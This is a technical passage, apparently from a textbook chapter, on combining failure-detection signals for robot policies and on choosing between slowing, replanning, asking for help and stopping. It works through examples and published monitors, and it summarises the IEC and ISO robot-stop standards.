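OR, AND and voting rules use only whether each signal has crossed its threshold. If image novelty and action-chunk entropy both reach 90% of their thresholds, none of these rules raises an alarm. Yet two scores just below their thresholds may be better evidence of a fumble than one score slightly above. Additive fusion uses the size of each score. The monitor puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and compares the total with one threshold.

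### Scale, weights and threshold

A common way to scale a score s is to convert it to a z-score, z = (s − m) / σ, where m and σ are the score's mean and standard deviation in successful rollouts. A z-score of 2 then means two standard deviations above normal for every signal. With n signals, the risk score is

R = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Suppose entropy in successful mug rollouts averages 4 bits with a standard deviation of 1, and novelty averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If entropy is now 5.5 bits and novelty is 0.45, both z-scores are 1.5. With weights of 1, the risk score is 3.

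To set the threshold, the designer applies the conformal procedure to the highest total in each successful calibration rollout. The limit on false alarms then holds for any weights and any dependence between the signals, as long as the designer chose the scales and weights using other rollouts. Poor weights make the monitor detect fewer failures.

Some designers pick the weights by judgement. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) does this for commands to a wireless network. The weights are 0.3 for the command's risk class, 0.3 for how outdated the system's information is, 0.2 for conflicts with other commands and 0.2 for competition for resources. Each weight limits what its term can contribute, so outdated information adds at most 0.3, however old it is. The full system therefore requires each command to pass a separate feasibility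 check.

### Where the best weights come from

Every combination of readings has one probability in successful rollouts and another in failed ones. If the monitor raises an alarm for a given combination, the first probability adds to its false-alarm rate and the second to its detection rate. With a fixed budget of false alarms, the monitor should therefore raise alarms for the combinations with the highest likelihood ratio,

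Λ = p(readings | failure) / p(readings | success),

until the budget runs out. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test detects more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

If the signals are independent given the outcome, both probabilities are products with one factor per signal. The logarithm turns the products into a sum:

log Λ = Σ log [p(zᵢ | failure) / p(zᵢ | success)]

Suppose each signal z has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and failure raises its mean from 0 to μ. Its term in the sum is μz − μ²/2. The constant can be moved into the threshold, so the best weight is μ, and a signal that failure shifts twice as far gets twice the weight. For other distributions, the best term may be nonlinear in z, in which case a weighted sum is only an approximation.

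Chair and Varshney applied the same idea in 1986 to sensors that each send only a yes-or-no decision. A signal with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f adds log(d/f) to the total if it raises an alarm and log((1 − d)/(1 − f)) if it does not. Here are the terms for three signals with invented rates:

| Signal | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Added by an alarm | Added by no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
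| Image novelty | 60% | 30% | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| Entropy | 60% | 10% | +1.79 | −0.81 |
| Wrong goal | 20% | 1% | +3.00 | −0.21 |

A wrong-goal alarm adds more to the risk score than alarms from the other two signals combined, because it almost never occurs in successful rollouts. Its absence is only weak evidence of success, because most failures don't trigger it.

### When signals depend on one another

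If two signals measure the same thing, the sum counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a designer adds an exact copy of the entropy signal. An entropy alarm is 6 times as likely in a failed rollout as in a successful one. If the policy fails in 5% of rollouts, one alarm raises the probability of failure to 24%. Adding the scores from both signals multiplies the odds of failure by 36 instead of 6, which gives a probability of 65%, although the copy adds no information.

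Dependence also makes a threshold calculated for independent scores too low. For two independent z-scores, a threshold of 2.33 on their sum gives 5% false alarms. If their correlation is 0.5, the same threshold gives 9%. Calibrating on recorded totals corrects the false-alarm rate but does not correct the weights. If a monitor has two novelty scores with a correlation of 0.9 and one unrelated score, and failure shifts all three equally, the best weights are about 0.53 for each novelty score and 1 for the unrelated one. The two novelty scores together get only slightly more weight than the unrelated score.

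The independence assumption is also wrong when robots fail in several different ways. Suppose a fifth of failures are wrong-goal errors, the wrong-goal signal catches all of these and no other failures, and novelty and entropy raise alarms in them no more often than in successes. If only the wrong-goal signal raises an alarm, the scores in the table add up to 3.00 − 0.56 − 0.81 = 1.63, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5. The true ratio is 20. The sum is too low because it subtracts for the missing novelty and entropy alarms, which would usually be missing in a wrong-goal error anyway.

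### The sum, OR and AND at the same false-alarm rate

A calculation with two independent signals shows when adding their scores is better than using a logical rule. In successful rollouts, both signals are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rule makes one decision per rollout, with its threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts.

For the sum, the standard deviation is √2, so the threshold is 1.645 × √2 = 2.33. If failure raises both means by 1, the sum's mean becomes 2, and it exceeds 2.33 in 41% of failures. If failure raises only one mean by 2, the sum's mean is again 2 and the detection rate is unchanged. The other rules respond differently:

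| Rule | Alarm when | Failure shifts both signals by 1 | Failure shifts one signal by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total exceeds 2.33 | 41% | 41% |
| OR | either exceeds 1.95 | 31% | 53% |
| AND | both exceed 0.76 | 35% | 20% |
| One signal alone | it exceeds 1.64 | 26% | 64% if it is the shifted signal, 5% if not |

The sum works best when a failure raises several scores slightly, as a fumble might. The earlier reading, with both z-scores at 1.5, crosses the sum's threshold but neither of the OR thresholds. OR works better when a failure shows in only one signal, as it would if the robot moved a mug smoothly to the wrong coaster.

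The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. If the designer knows that failure shifts only the first signal, the best score puts all the weight on that signal, and the detection rate is 64%. If failure is equally likely to shift either signal by 2, the likelihood ratio is the average of e^(2z₁ − 2) and e^(2z₂ − 2). The larger z-score mostly determines this average, so the best test is close to OR rather than a weighted sum.

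### Low scores can cancel a high one

When a policy makes a confident error, the signals that miss it may be lower than usual. Suppose that in rollout 10 the wrong-goal signal has a z-score of 4, entropy is at −1.5 because the policy is certain, and novelty is at −1 because the scene is familiar. With equal weights, the total is 1.5. For three independent signals, a 5% false-alarm rate needs a threshold of 2.85, so the monitor misses a failure that one signal detects clearly.

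One remedy is clipping, which replaces every negative z-score with zero before adding. The total in this example becomes 4, which exceeds the recalculated threshold of about 3.1, so the monitor raises an alarm. In the comparison of two signals, the clipped sum detects 40% of failures that shift both signals, one percentage point less than the plain sum, and 48% of failures that shift only one, seven points more than the plain sum.

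Clipping negative scores to zero also removes justified reassurance. When a new cereal box raises the novelty score, low entropy is a good reason not to stop the arm. A designer can therefore clip only some signals, or set the lower limit at −1 instead of zero. An upper limit is also useful, because an unfamiliar object can raise a novelty score so high that no other signal could offset it.

Another remedy is to give a signal its own veto threshold and raise an alarm whenever the signal crosses it, whatever the total is. Each veto uses up part of the false-alarm budget. If the sum gets 4% and a veto on each of the two signals gets 0.5%, the detection rates are 38% and 44%, slightly worse than with clipping. But a veto guarantees that a sufficiently high reading raises an alarm, which matters for a limit on force or distance from a person.

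Fitting the weights requires failed rollouts, because successful ones show only how a signal normally behaves, not how much failure changes it. The fitted weights also depend on the mix of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues' real arm hardly ever went for the wrong object, so weights fitted on its failures would give a wrong-goal signal almost no influence and would work poorly on their simulated benchmark. When representative failures aren't available, equal weights on clipped scores are a reasonable starting point.

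A total also hides the cause of an alarm. A score of 5 could come from a dark image or a stalled arm, and the two may need different responses. The monitor should therefore record each term along with the total.

### Weighted sums in published monitors

Römer and colleagues tried a weighted sum of FIPER's novelty and entropy scores. They report that it performed no better than their AND rule and added a task-dependent parameter, but they give no figures. It is unclear whether combining these two signals helps much in any form. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, tested FIPER in eight simulated settings and on one real robot, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. FIPER detected 57% of failures on average, and entropy alone detected 58%.

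*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) reports a small gain from adding two scores. The first predicts how far a proposed action chunk deviates from what a human demonstrator would do. The second is the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's internal activations from those in successful demonstrations. This distance corrects for correlations, so activations that usually rise together do not count several times. Across 600 simulated rollouts of π₀, the AUROC was 0.884 for the action score, 0.922 for the distance and 0.937 for their weighted sum.

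The gain was smaller in a second test, which covered familiar and unfamiliar tasks from four simulated benchmarks. The sum improved on the better of the two scores by an average of 0.006. In four of the eight comparisons, it matched the better score to three decimal places, which may mean the designers tuned the weight separately for each comparison. Lyu and colleagues use the sum only for evaluation. In operation, the robot pauses when the distance is high, and it uses the action score to choose the best of ten proposed chunks.

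Other monitors scale the scores and take the most alarming one instead of adding them, which is a form of OR. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes the largest of three z-scores. This raised the detection score from 0.89 to 0.93 on one set of simulated tasks and from 0.92 to 0.97 on another, but each set had at most 25 failures.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) converts two scores to ranks and uses the more alarming rank. One score is a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's activations, and the other measures the disagreement between successive action chunks. This method needs no weights and no knowledge of which score is better, but it can do worse than the better score alone. When π₀.₅ handled blocks on a real robot, the disagreement score reached 0.95 on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms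 that are genuine, compared with 0.81 for the combination and 0.73 for the distance. However, the combination was the only method to rank among the top three on nearly all tasks.

### Learning the combination from data

Logistic regression is the simplest way to fit weights. It models the log-odds of failure as a weighted sum of the signals plus a constant, and finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Because it fits all the weights together, it can give less weight to each of two overlapping signals. *ROBOGATE* (2026) fitted such a model to 20,000 runs of a robot arm and reached an AUROC of 0.780. The model's inputs were properties of the task, such as friction and the object's mass, so it estimates a task's risk in advance instead of monitoring a rollout.

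A neural network can also learn interactions, such as that novelty matters only when entropy is high. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, go further and skip the separate scores. Their network checks each action chunk before the robot executes it:

1. A pretrained model processes the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and the proposed chunk.
2. The network averages the model's activations separately for each of these four inputs and joins the results into one vector.
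3. One small network converts the vector into the probability that the chunk is valid. Another predicts the chunk's advantage, which is how much better things should go after it than expected beforehand.
4. If the probability is below 0.275, the policy proposes a new chunk. After five rejected chunks, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted advantage.

Sun and colleagues trained the network on about 1.18 million chunks from simulated rollouts. The labels came from a critic, a model that estimates future reward, with an extra penalty for chunks shortly before a failure. Only about 5% of the chunks were invalid, so they raised the invalid share to 30% of each training batch. They also used a loss function that gives less weight to easy examples. A valid chunk's loss is multiplied by 0.01 if the network already gives it a 90% probability of being valid, and by 0.25 if that probability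 is 50%.

In the final test, Pre-VLA caught 98% of invalid chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9% of valid ones, down from 33% without the special loss and a calibrated threshold on the probability. Of the chunks it rejected, 72% were invalid. Given the 98% and 4.9% rates, that figure implies that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid, but the paper states 20%. If the share were 5%, as in the original data, only about half the rejections would be correct.

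Pre-VLA raised the policy's average success rate on four simulated benchmarks from 31% to 38%. Choosing randomly among several proposed chunks did not consistently improve success, so the gain came from the check rather than the extra proposals. The average time per decision rose from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. Because the network takes the instruction as input, it could in principle detect a wrong goal, but Sun and colleagues do not report results by type of failure.

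Few robot teams have this much data. *SAFE* (2025) reduces labelling by requiring only the outcome of each rollout, not when the failure began. But when Rao and colleagues trained SAFE on 16 successful and 16 failed rollouts per simulated setting, its detection rate ranged from 23% to 83% across the eight settings. When trained on three of each on the real robot, it detected 38% of failures, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between repeats.

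A monitor can also collect training data after deployment. The one in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps learning from the outcomes of new rollouts and takes about 2 milliseconds per policy query on a small onboard computer. Its threshold must be updated only after successful rollouts. When it was also updated after failed rollouts, their high scores raised it, and the monitor detected 29% of failures instead of 94%. With updates only after successes, the false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9% in most tests, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed at once.

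### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor can also add evidence from successive queries. A running total, which Agia uses for nearly every signal, grows even when nothing is wrong. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, subtracts the normal level first. Rao and colleagues apply it to robot policies as

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ₀ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here zₜ is the raw score, μ₀ is its average in successful rollouts, and k is a small allowance for noise. The total rises only when the score exceeds μ₀ + k. It cannot fall below zero, so a long normal period does not delay a later alarm.

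Suppose a score normally equals 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 4. A shadow that raises the score to 5 for one query lifts S to 3.5, and S then returns to zero over the next seven queries. If a slipping mug raises the score to 3 and keeps it there, S grows by 1.5 per query and crosses the threshold on the third query. If a weaker problem holds the score at 2, S crosses the threshold on the ninth. The earlier sliding window of five queries, with a threshold of 10, would never raise an alarm for the weaker problem.

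CUSUM also follows from the likelihood ratio. For a normally distributed score with standard deviation σ, each value z adds evidence for a shift of size D in proportion to z − μ₀ − D/2, so the best allowance is half the shift the designer wants to detect. Rao and colleagues use an allowance of k = 0.25σ, which suits a persistent shift of half a standard deviation. They set the alarm threshold from the highest value of S in each of 50 successful rollouts.

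The paper's main score measures how much the policy's path from random noise to a finished action chunk bends. The path is straight when the policy is certain. Because the policy already computes this path, the score adds almost no computation. With CUSUM, it detected 69% of failures on average, compared with 64% for SAFE. It missed confident errors. In one rollout, the score stayed low when the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one.

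Separate totals can help locate a problem. Rao and colleagues computed one CUSUM for each arm of a two-armed robot and covered the left wrist camera during a task. The left arm's total crossed its threshold after 1.2 seconds, and the right arm's after 16.5 seconds.

### Sequential tests with a guarantee

An e-process accumulates evidence by multiplication and has a false-alarm guarantee that needs no calibration rollouts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a barrier certificate, a function B of the robot's state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average from one step to the next, and the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B. A certificate learned from data may be wrong or stop being valid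 when conditions change.

The test works like repeated betting. The monitor starts with evidence M₀ = 1 and at each step bets that B will rise:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)))

The monitor chooses the stake λₜ before it sees the next state xₜ₊₁, and the stake can be at most 1/B(xₜ) so that M never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 10. Suppose B starts at 0.04 and rises by 20% at every step. If the monitor always uses the largest allowed stake, M passes 10 at the thirteenth step, when B is about 0.43. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is additive fusion over time.

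Early reassurance can hide later evidence here too. Cao and colleagues set the stake according to recent changes in B. If all changes since the start counted equally, their sum would be the current B minus its starting value. When B falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then climbs to 0.4, that sum stays negative, so the monitor would not bet at all during the climb. Cao and colleagues therefore multiply the accumulated changes by 0.92 at each step, so that older changes gradually stop mattering.

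The guarantee covers alarms raised while the certificate is valid, not all alarms in successful rollouts. In one simulated system with an invalid certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them left the safe region. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but an operator would probably regard them as false.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π₀.₅ with injected faults such as rotated motion commands. Stopping the arm at each alarm reduced the share of rollouts that left the workspace from 46% to 11%. To get earlier alarms, they used a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in rollouts without faults. Some faults pushed the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated, so fast failures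 still need a direct limit on position or speed.

A monitor can combine e-processes from several signals by averaging them, even if the signals depend on one another. If no single process is expected to grow, their average isn't either, so the monitor can raise an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. With two processes and α = 10%, an OR rule that gives each process half the false-alarm budget raises an alarm only when one of them reaches 20. The average is then at least 10, so averaging raises an alarm no later than the OR rule does. It can also raise one earlier, such as when the two processes are at 14 and 7.

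## Choosing between slowing, asking for help and stopping

An alarm only helps if the robot then does something safer than what it was about to do. The simplest response is to halt. Of the two monitors in a later worked example, GUARDIAN responds this way, while the other chooses between acting and holding (ACT/HOLD). A graded response offers several interventions of increasing severity. For example, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a supervising layer that can interrupt the robot, roll back, start a recovery routine or ask for human approval.

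Research on this choice is less developed than research on detection. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, calls intervention triggered by uncertainty immature. Lou and colleagues leave using their signals to trigger recovery for future work.

### Seven responses to an alarm

The times in the table are rough estimates for the control loop described earlier, with 20 actions per second and a new action chunk every 400 milliseconds.

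| Response | Time it needs | Main cost | When it is itself unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Under 0.1 s to begin | A longer task | The movement needs momentum, as in pouring or walking |
| Execute shorter chunks | Up to 0.4 s | More policy queries | The arm jitters because successive plans disagree |
| Replan | 0.1 s for a small policy, many seconds for a large model | Computation and delay | The arm keeps following the old plan meanwhile |
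| Hold position | A fraction of a second | A paused task | The arm is holding a hot pan over someone's hand |
| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes | The person's attention | The situation gets worse during the wait |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | One control step | Usually an unfinished task | The robot is in a state the controller cannot handle |
| Protective stop | A fraction of a second, plus braking distance | A lost task and a restart | The robot needs power to balance |

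In tests by Lou and colleagues, warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure. That is enough time for three more policy queries or for an arm to brake, but a person will rarely have understood a request for help by then. The robot should therefore make waiting safe, for example by slowing down or holding still, before it asks for help.

Shorter chunks help when the scene has changed since the last image. If the arm executes four actions per query instead of eight, the policy gets a new image every 200 milliseconds and runs twice as often. With one action per query, the policy would have to finish each query in 50 milliseconds, but the policy described earlier needs 54, so the arm would pause after every action. Shorter chunks don't correct a confident error, because each new query produces the same wrong target.

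An arm can often pause safely, but a humanoid in mid-stride cannot, because it stays upright by moving its feet. It also falls if it loses power. The safest response for such robots is a movement, such as putting down a pan, or finishing the step and crouching. The designer has to build a simple controller for that movement and test it in advance.

### Response bands from expected cost

Expected cost gives a way to choose. Suppose that a failure does harm worth 100 units, and that p is the probability of failure if the robot carries on. Slowing down costs 1 unit and averts 60% of the harm. Stopping costs 10 units and averts 95%. The expected costs are

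- continue: 100p
- slow down: 1 + 40p
- stop: 10 + 5p

Slowing is better than continuing when 1 + 40p < 100p, which means p > 1/60, or about 1.7%. Stopping is better than slowing when 10 + 5p < 1 + 40p, which means p > 9/35, or about 26%.

| Failure probability | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 10.05 | Continue |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 10.25 | Slow down |
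| 20% | 20.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | Slow down |
| 40% | 40.0 | 17.0 | 12.0 | Stop |

In general, if the harm is H and response i costs cᵢ and averts a share aᵢ, the robot should switch from response i to a more effective response j when

p > (cⱼ − cᵢ) / (H · (aⱼ − aᵢ)).

If stopping were the only response, the robot should stop when the estimated risk exceeds 10.5%. Adding the option to slow down makes the robot respond earlier and stop less often. But slowing is only worth including if it averts at least 9.5% of the harm, because otherwise either continuing or stopping is better at every risk level.

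More responses create more risk bands. Suppose that asking a person carries a penalty of 4 units and averts 85% of the harm when there is time for an answer. The robot should then slow down when the risk exceeds 1.7%, ask above 12% and stop above 60%. The share of harm that a response averts depends on how much time is left. If the mug will hit the floor in one second, the answer comes too late and the band for asking disappears.

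The best choice also depends on the type of failure. Slowing may rescue a fumble, but an arm that moves slowly to the wrong coaster still puts the mug in the wrong place. Misplacing the mug also does little harm. If that harm is 5 units, and a quick question carries a penalty of 1 unit and averts 90% of the harm, the robot should ask when the probability of this error is above 22%. Stopping, with a penalty of 10 units, would never be worthwhile.

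The expected loss from a response must include any danger the response creates. If a sudden stop gives a humanoid a 30% chance of a fall that does 50 units of harm, the expected loss from stopping rises from 10 units to 25. With the original harm of 100 units, the threshold for stopping rises from 26% to 69%.

### Why the probability has to be calibrated

Most monitor scores aren't probabilities of failure, so the bands can't be applied to them directly. The probability of failure after an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. In the earlier example, if the policy fails in 5% of rollouts, an entropy alarm means a 24% chance of failure, so the robot should slow down. If the policy fails in 40% of rollouts, the same alarm means an 80% chance of failure, so the robot should stop.

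Even without an alarm, the better policy has a 2.3% chance of failing, which is above the 1.7% threshold. Under these costs, the robot should always move slowly. A designer who finds that unreasonable should recheck the costs or consider whether the policy is ready to run at full speed.

A badly calibrated probability leads to the wrong response:

| Stated probability | True probability | Response chosen | Expected cost | Best response | Its expected cost |
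|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | Continue | 20 | Slow down | 9 |
| 30% | 5% | Stop | 10.25 | Slow down | 3 |
| 10% | 30% | Slow down | 13 | Stop | 11.5 |

The last row is the overconfident group from the earlier example of temperature scaling. The correction raised the stated failure probability to 25%, still just below the threshold for stopping. The robot would therefore keep choosing the wrong response, but the added loss is small because slowing and stopping lead to nearly the same loss near the threshold.

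The lowest band is the hardest to check because a model has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and failures at these rates are rare. If the true failure rate is 3%, 100 rollouts have about a one in five chance of producing at most one failure.

A designer who has only successful rollouts cannot estimate failure probabilities, but can instead set two conformal thresholds on the same score. For example, the robot could slow down in at most 20% of successful rollouts and stop in at most 2%, which requires at least 49 calibration rollouts. If unnecessarily slowing down counts as a loss of 1 unit and unnecessarily stopping as a loss of 10, the average loss from unnecessary interventions is at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.4 units per successful rollout. These thresholds may still be far from the best ones.

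### Hysteresis and minimum hold times

An estimate that hovers around a threshold makes the robot switch back and forth. If six successive queries give failure probabilities of 24%, 27%, 25%, 28%, 24% and 27%, a robot with a single threshold at 26% switches between slowing and stopping five times in two seconds. Each switch jerks the arm and whatever it is holding, and a person nearby can't tell what the robot will do next.

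Hysteresis prevents this by using a lower threshold for leaving a level than for entering it. If the robot stops above 26% and resumes only below 15%, it stops once in this example and stays stopped. A minimum hold time can also require the robot to stay at the more cautious level for a set period, such as two seconds, or five queries. Neither rule should delay a move to a more cautious level.

The intervention also changes the signals. When an arm stops, the image stops changing and successive plans may agree, so the score can fall even though the danger remains. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that the robot can safely resume. A better condition for resuming is a new plan that passes the checks, or a person's approval.

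Slowing the robot can raise the progress signal of Bhardwaj and colleagues. If the arm performs a 20-second task at half speed, three quarters of the work remains after 10 seconds instead of half. The signal rises to 0.25, and the monitor may stop a robot that is late only because the monitor slowed it down. One remedy is to run the progress clock at half speed too. For other signals, the designer should check the thresholds on rollouts at reduced speed.

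### A verified table of permitted actions

Some monitors avoid probabilities by using fixed limits. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, describes one for robots that work beside people. It compares the measured distance to a person, the robot's speed and the contact force with set limits, and assigns one of four risk levels. Distance alone can give any of the first three. Excessive speed raises the level to at least "warning", excessive force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal always gives "emergency". A table then lists the permitted actions:

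| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so proofs about the monitor apply to the code that runs. These proofs show that the monitor always chooses the least severe permitted action and lets the robot continue unrestricted only at the "safe" level.

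The proofs don't show that the limits or the table are right for a particular robot. The table permits an emergency stop at every level and nothing else at the highest. This is based on the assumption that a more severe stop is always at least as safe, which is false for a walking humanoid. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, without hysteresis, so a person standing at the edge of the warning distance could make it switch rapidly between levels. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations but has not yet connected it to a physical robot.

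### What a protective stop achieves

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of stopping most clearly. They ran the policy π₀.₅ on three simulated tasks with six kinds of injected fault, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand. When an alarm was raised, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joint brakes. They ran the same 180 faulty rollouts with and without the stop, and with three alarm thresholds.

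| Response | Rollouts that left the safe region | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 |
| Stop, threshold lower early in the rollout | 19 | 10 |
| Stop, constant threshold | 40 | 10 |
| Stop, threshold higher early in the rollout | 65 | 12 |
| Corrected commands instead of a stop | 1 | 101 |

With the most sensitive threshold, the stop prevented 64 exits but interrupted two tasks that would otherwise have been completed. When an alarm came before an exit, the median gap was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, which is plenty of time to brake.

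Stopping the robot reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, mainly because the faults had already ruined most of them. The weak push of 10 newtons is a better test of unnecessary stops. None of the 30 rollouts with this push left the safe region, but the monitor stopped 15 of them, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Without faults, the robot completed 26 of 30 tasks whether or not the monitor could stop it.

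The total penalty also includes the stops. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty rollouts. If each stop has a penalty of 10 units and each exit 100, the total falls from 8,300 units to 3,270. Stopping lowers the total penalty here as long as an exit is at least 2.1 times as bad as a stop.

Stopping does not complete the task. In the last row of the table, Cao and colleagues used a few extra rollouts to estimate how the arm's actual movement differed from the commanded one, and adjusted the commands to compensate. This worked well partly because the faults stayed constant. Adjusting the commands this way would not help if the policy had chosen the wrong coaster.

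### Switching to shorter steps

Large general-purpose models can now control robots directly, but they are slow. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does so, model calls take up more than 90% of the task time, according to Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMATCH*. Long sequences of actions reduce the number of calls but leave the robot without feedback in between. Their system, MATCH, uses a monitor to decide when to switch:

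1. The model produces either a long sequence for moving through free space or a short one, of at most 10 steps, for precise work such as aligning a grasp.
2. It also writes conditions for the monitor to check, for example that an object in the gripper must not shift by more than a set distance.
3. A local program checks the conditions at every control step, without calling the model.
4. If a condition fails during a long sequence, the robot interrupts it and sends the measurements to the model, which chooses the next actions.

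The monitor also interrupts a long sequence if a measurement is missing, and the robot uses short steps until the measurement returns. The monitor does not interrupt short sequences, because brief disturbances are common during contact and the sequence will end soon.

In five simulated rollouts of putting bottles into a bin, the model produced 155 long sequences, and the monitor interrupted 41 of them. The model could respond to an interruption in different ways. It switched to short steps after 28 interruptions and continued with a revised long sequence after the other 13.

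Yang and colleagues also found that adding the monitor raised the average task score from 0.61 to 0.73 for the bottles and from 0.22 to 0.36 for building a tower. It also increased the number of model calls by 14% and 32%, respectively. Each task had only five test layouts, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. A version that used a fixed length of 10 steps throughout scored 0.34 and 0.08, but it also lacked MATCH's planning.

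### Rejecting an action and replanning

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, add three checks, called gates, to robots that a general-purpose model controls:

- The task gate checks the instruction and the camera images before planning starts. If it rejects the task, the robot doesn't begin.
- The action gate checks each proposed action. If it rejects one, the model has to propose another.
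- The commit gate checks hard-to-reverse steps within a longer action, currently opening the gripper and pouring. The robot pauses at that point and continues only if the gate approves.

In one task, the model proposes to carry a cup of water over a laptop. The action gate rejects the route, the model plans a detour, and the commit gate checks the cup's position before the gripper opens. Simply halting would have prevented the same danger but left the cup undelivered.

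Zhu and colleagues compared robots with and without LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each. With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the share of runs with actual or potential harm fell from 11.2% to zero, and the share that ended safely and successfully rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. The gates account for only part of this improvement, because LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy. The task gate blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner refused the rest.

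Replanning helps only if the planner can find a safer action. The action and commit gates cannot end a task, so a weak planner can keep proposing unsafe actions until the gates allow one. With the smaller GPT-6 Luna as the planner, LEASH reduced the harm rate from 61% to 13%. On a physical arm with 13 tasks, Grok 4.7 caused harm in ten runs without LEASH and five with it. Four other planners caused no harm with LEASH, but 13 runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20% for each planner.

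The speed of the check matters too. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a faster model that returns only a score. It lengthened the average run by 1.7%, from 245 to 249 seconds.

The four planners that caused no harm with LEASH never safely completed two tasks near people, moving a cleaver around a hand and passing someone a small knife. They also failed at both tasks without LEASH.

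### Wider margins around unpredictable people

A robot near a person can respond to uncertainty by keeping a greater distance. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this for a small quadcopter that shares a room with someone walking. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known goal and gives each possible step u a probability proportional to

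e^(β·Q(u)),

where Q(u) is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. The number β expresses confidence in this model of the person. If β is high, the robot expects the person to walk straight to the goal. If β is close to zero, every direction is about equally likely, so the predicted positions spread out.

The robot updates its belief about β after every observed step. Suppose a person can walk straight ahead (Q = 0), step aside (Q = −0.5) or turn sharply (Q = −2), and the robot initially considers β = 10 and β = 0.05 equally likely. Stepping aside has a probability of 0.7% under the first value and 34% under the second. After one step aside, the probability that β is 10 falls from 50% to 2%. The predicted probability that the person will walk straight ahead next drops from 67% to 36%, so the robot has to allow for the other directions.

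The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that checking each moment separately underestimates the risk of the whole path, and they rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

The test used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated quadcopter. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept farther from them than robots with a fixed high or low β and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance from them as the other robots did and was several seconds faster. It had no clear advantage when people behaved as the model predicted.

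The people in the recordings could not react to the robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that a new robot plan changes how people move, so margins set in advance from their earlier movements lose their guarantee. Its method simulates how people would respond to each proposed plan and recalculates the margins. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) learns from recorded data how large the margin should be in a given situation to meet a chosen risk level.

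### What industrial standards require

Stopping a machine can mean several things. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

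An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop suits a robot that has to keep holding something or resume quickly, but a fault could start the robot moving again, so a separate function has to check that it stays still.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-1, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. In general, a person triggers an emergency stop, while a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger a protective stop automatically. It also covers restarting after a stop, monitored standstill, speed limits, and limits on stopping time and distance. According to IBF Solutions, both parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised European standards on 7 September 2026.

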